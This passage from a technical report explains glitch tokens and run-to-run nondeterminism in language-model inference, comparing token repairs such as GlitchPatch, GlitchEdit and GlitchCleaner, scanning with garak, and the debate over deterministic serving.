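| 0.375 | 177 | 34.7% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 33.5% |
| 1.5 | 128 | 33.1% |

At the widest margin, the share of answers that differed between a single run and a batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. The smallest margin lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance, but it removed only a tenth of these differences.

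The remaining flips were no harder to cause, since half of them still occurred at gaps of 0.125 or less, as before. The benefit also didn't carry over to programming problems, and in a separate test of six small models, two gained nothing at the recommended margin. This kind of training can therefore reduce the number of flips but can't guarantee repeatable output.

It also rewards the model for choosing a token by a clear margin, whether or not that token is correct. An earlier version tried to widen the correct token's lead. This backfired because, when the correct token ranked third or seventh, raising it often brought it level with the top token and created a new near tie. The final version widens the lead of whichever token the model already ranks first. If the model misreads a glitch token, this could make the wrong answer more stable.

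### Repairs inside the model

Repairing glitch tokens starts with a list of those a particular model mishandles. While the model is running, Zhang and colleagues' GlitchProber then compares the activity in some of the later layers with statistics from normal tokens and corrects the values that depart from them. This monitoring slows every response.

GlitchEdit, from Tang and colleagues' earlier paper, changes a glitch token's embedding once, before the model is run. It mixes the embedding with those of one to ten similar normal tokens and tests different proportions. If the glitch token's embedding is (0.1, 0.1) and the normal tokens' embeddings average (1.5, 1.0), an equal mixture is (0.8, 0.55). The edited model runs as fast as before. But in models with tied embeddings, the edit also changes how the model scores that token as a possible output.

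GlitchCleaner, by Fan, Li and Li (2026), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, called a LoRA adapter. A gate is meant to switch the adapter on only for the listed glitch tokens. Training the adapter takes longer than preparing any of the other repairs.

All three methods need access to the model's internals. A company that has already tested and deployed a model would have to test it again after such a change. Tang and colleagues designed GlitchPatch to avoid this by changing only the token numbers the model receives.

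### Why deleting the merge rule makes things worse

The simplest repair from outside is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller pieces. Tang and colleagues tried this on two models:

| Model | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Glitch rate before | Glitch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% (about 8,100) | 9.7% (about 10,300) | 17.2% | 18.9% |
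| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.7% (about 12,000) | 6.5% (about 14,200) | 11.9% | 12.7% |

The overall rate rose because many glitch tokens are also used to build longer, normal tokens, as "rastructure" is for "Infrastructure". Llama-3.1-8B has nearly five times as many normal tokens as glitch tokens, so breaking a tenth of the normal tokens affects more tokens than fixing a third of the glitch tokens.

Deleting more rules made the pieces even smaller and did more damage to normal tokens each time, without reliably fixing more glitch tokens. Of the three levels of deletion, Llama-3.1-8B did best with the deepest and Qwen3.8-27B with the middle one.

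Splitting only the glitch tokens and leaving the merge rules in place avoids the damage, but a fixed way of splitting doesn't repair enough of them. Splitting each token into the two pieces joined by its last merge fixed 38% to 44% of the glitch tokens in three models. Splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54%, even with no limit on length.

### Spelling one token with others

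GlitchPatch chooses the pieces separately for each token, using any normal tokens in the vocabulary that together spell the same string. In an invented example, "rastructure" could be spelled as "ra" + "structure" or as "rast" + "ructure". The program first ranks the spellings by a quick estimate of how reliably the model handles the pieces, alone and next to each other. It keeps at most eight and discards any that fail a basic test of repeating, spelling or counting.

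It then tests the survivors on twelve further prompts and scores each one:

U = fixed / 12 − 2 × broken / passed − 0.02 × added / 8

"Passed" is the number of prompts on which the original token worked. "Fixed" is the number of failures the new spelling corrects, "broken" is the number of successes it turns into failures, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. The factor of 2 makes the penalty for breaking a success larger than the penalty for leaving a failure uncorrected.

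If the original token passes six of the twelve prompts, the two spellings might score as follows:

| Spelling | Fixed | Broken | Added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ra" + "structure" | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.417 − 0 − 0.0025 = 0.414 |
| "rast" + "ructure" | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 − 0.333 − 0.0025 = 0.164 |

GlitchPatch selects "ra" + "structure", although the other spelling corrects more failures. It tests the selected spelling on four new prompts and stores the replacement rule only if the model passes all four. Otherwise it keeps the original token and doesn't try the other spelling.

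Suppose a user pastes text in which a line break has split "Infrastructure" and left "rastructure" at the start of a line. If the tokenizer produces the single number for "rastructure", GlitchPatch replaces it with the numbers for "ra" and "structure" before the model runs. The text doesn't change. Where "Infrastructure" appears in full, the tokenizer still produces its usual single token, because the merge rules are intact.

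### How well the token repairs work

Tang and colleagues compared the four repairs on ten models. The figures for fixed tokens and time are averages, and the number of broken tokens is a total:

| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Preparation | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 382 | 2.2 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 182 | 4.3 hours | none |
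| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 713 | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 0 | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch's figure is zero by design, because it never replaces a normal token. The other figures are less certain, because GlitchPatch's developers ran the comparison and adapted the competing methods for it themselves. In their own paper, Zhang and colleagues report an average repair rate of 50.06% for GlitchProber, about twice the figure in the table.

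The newer models or the adapted settings may explain the difference. Tang and colleagues' broad definition of a glitch token doesn't explain it, because GlitchProber's rate was even lower, at 22.9%, when they counted only the tokens that a model failed to repeat.

GlitchPatch also has an advantage in this test, because it selects its spellings with prompts about repeating, spelling and counting, and the final test uses the same three tasks in different words. The results on other tasks are better evidence. GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8% on questions about named things, sentences to copy and code to complete, all containing glitch tokens. That is a smaller improvement than a fix rate of 85% might suggest. GlitchCleaner came second with 57.9%.

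GlitchPatch cannot repair some glitch tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of them have no alternative spelling, mostly because they are single bytes or very short units. Most of the other failures had possible spellings, but none that scored well enough. The rules apply to one model and one tokenizer, so developers have to rebuild them after any further training. GlitchPatch also works only on the input, so it does not fix glitch tokens in the model's output.

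None of these repairs makes the server deterministic. Across the ten models and four general benchmarks, GlitchPatch replaced a token in a total of 489 questions. Five answers went from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. Tang and colleagues describe the two losses as borderline cases that flipped because the input had changed slightly. Batching can also flip borderline answers, before or after the repair.

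Repairing a glitch token might still make some answers more repeatable. If a model recognises a string and only has to repeat it, it should score the right answer so far above the alternatives that rounding can't change which one it picks. But no study appears to have measured how much answers vary from run to run before and after a token repair.

### Prevention and scanning

Developers can avoid most of these repairs by acting before training. They can build the tokenizer from the model's own training text, limit the influence of any single document, and trim leftover fragments from the vocabulary.

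Trimming the vocabulary is harder once the model is trained. If a tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", removing the "rastructure" entry, like deleting its merge rule, stops the tokenizer from producing "Infrastructure". To avoid this, the tokenizer would have to keep "rastructure" as an internal step and split it again whenever it remained in the final output, which is essentially what GlitchPatch does.

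A completely new vocabulary needs newly trained embeddings and can bring new problems, such as the Chinese spam phrases in GPT-4o's tokenizer.

Someone who can only send a model prompts and read its answers can use garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses. Its glitch probe has a fixed list of suspicious strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " guiActiveUn", and asks the model to repeat them, wording the request in six slightly different ways. A shorter version uses 100 of the strings. Both versions are off by default.

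Failing the garak probe is informative, but a model that passes could still have thousands of glitch tokens of its own. Most of the probe's list comes from the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared, and another model's tokenizer may split the same strings into familiar pieces. Where the weights are available, Land and Bartolo's ranking is a better starting point, because it flags suspicious tokens in the model itself. The garak probe also tests only whether the model fails to repeat a string, not whether its answer changes between identical requests.

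### The case against determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that identical output is a poor goal, because a language model represents a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and a single fixed answer hides the rest. A model might refuse a harmful request under greedy decoding but comply in one of a hundred sampled answers, so a safety test with one deterministic run per request would miss the danger. It might also fail a mathematics problem on its most likely path but solve it on several others.

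To support this, they tested 17 models on four language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They reworded the test items in three ways that kept the right answer the same, then divided the average accuracy on the reworded items by the accuracy on the originals. If a model scores 90% on the originals and an average of 75% on the reworded versions, the ratio is 0.83. They calculated this ratio once with greedy decoding and once with a majority vote over ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. Claude's ratios rose from 0.79–0.82 with greedy decoding to 0.85–0.91 with the vote.

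The test compares one answer with a vote over ten, so it shows the value of asking several times and combining the results. It doesn't show that a server should give unpredictable answers to identical requests. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from the numerical differences caused by batching. They also accept that deterministic modes are essential for debugging and for regression tests, which check that a change to a program hasn't altered its behaviour. They object to making determinism the normal way to run and evaluate models.

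Variation from batching is a poor way to discover what else a model might output. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 60% and another has 10%. Their logit gap is ln 6, or about 1.8. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's fine-tuned model, before they added the margin penalty, every flip occurred at a gap of 0.5 or less. A thousand requests at temperature zero would probably never produce the second token, while sampling at temperature 1 would choose it about once in ten attempts.

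Repeatable runs can still produce varied answers. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes how its deterministic mode works above temperature zero, using a seed for the random draws. The logits are meant to be the same on every run, so only the seed determines the answer. A tester can send one prompt with a hundred different seeds, get a hundred sampled answers, and later reproduce any of them from its seed. Xin and colleagues confirmed that sampled answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B replayed exactly under Detent, even in different batches.

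Greedy decoding on a deterministic server would return only one of the two wrong answers for " guiActiveUn" and would not show how close the other came to being chosen. If the two were nearly tied, sampling at temperature 1 with a few dozen seeds would very probably produce both.
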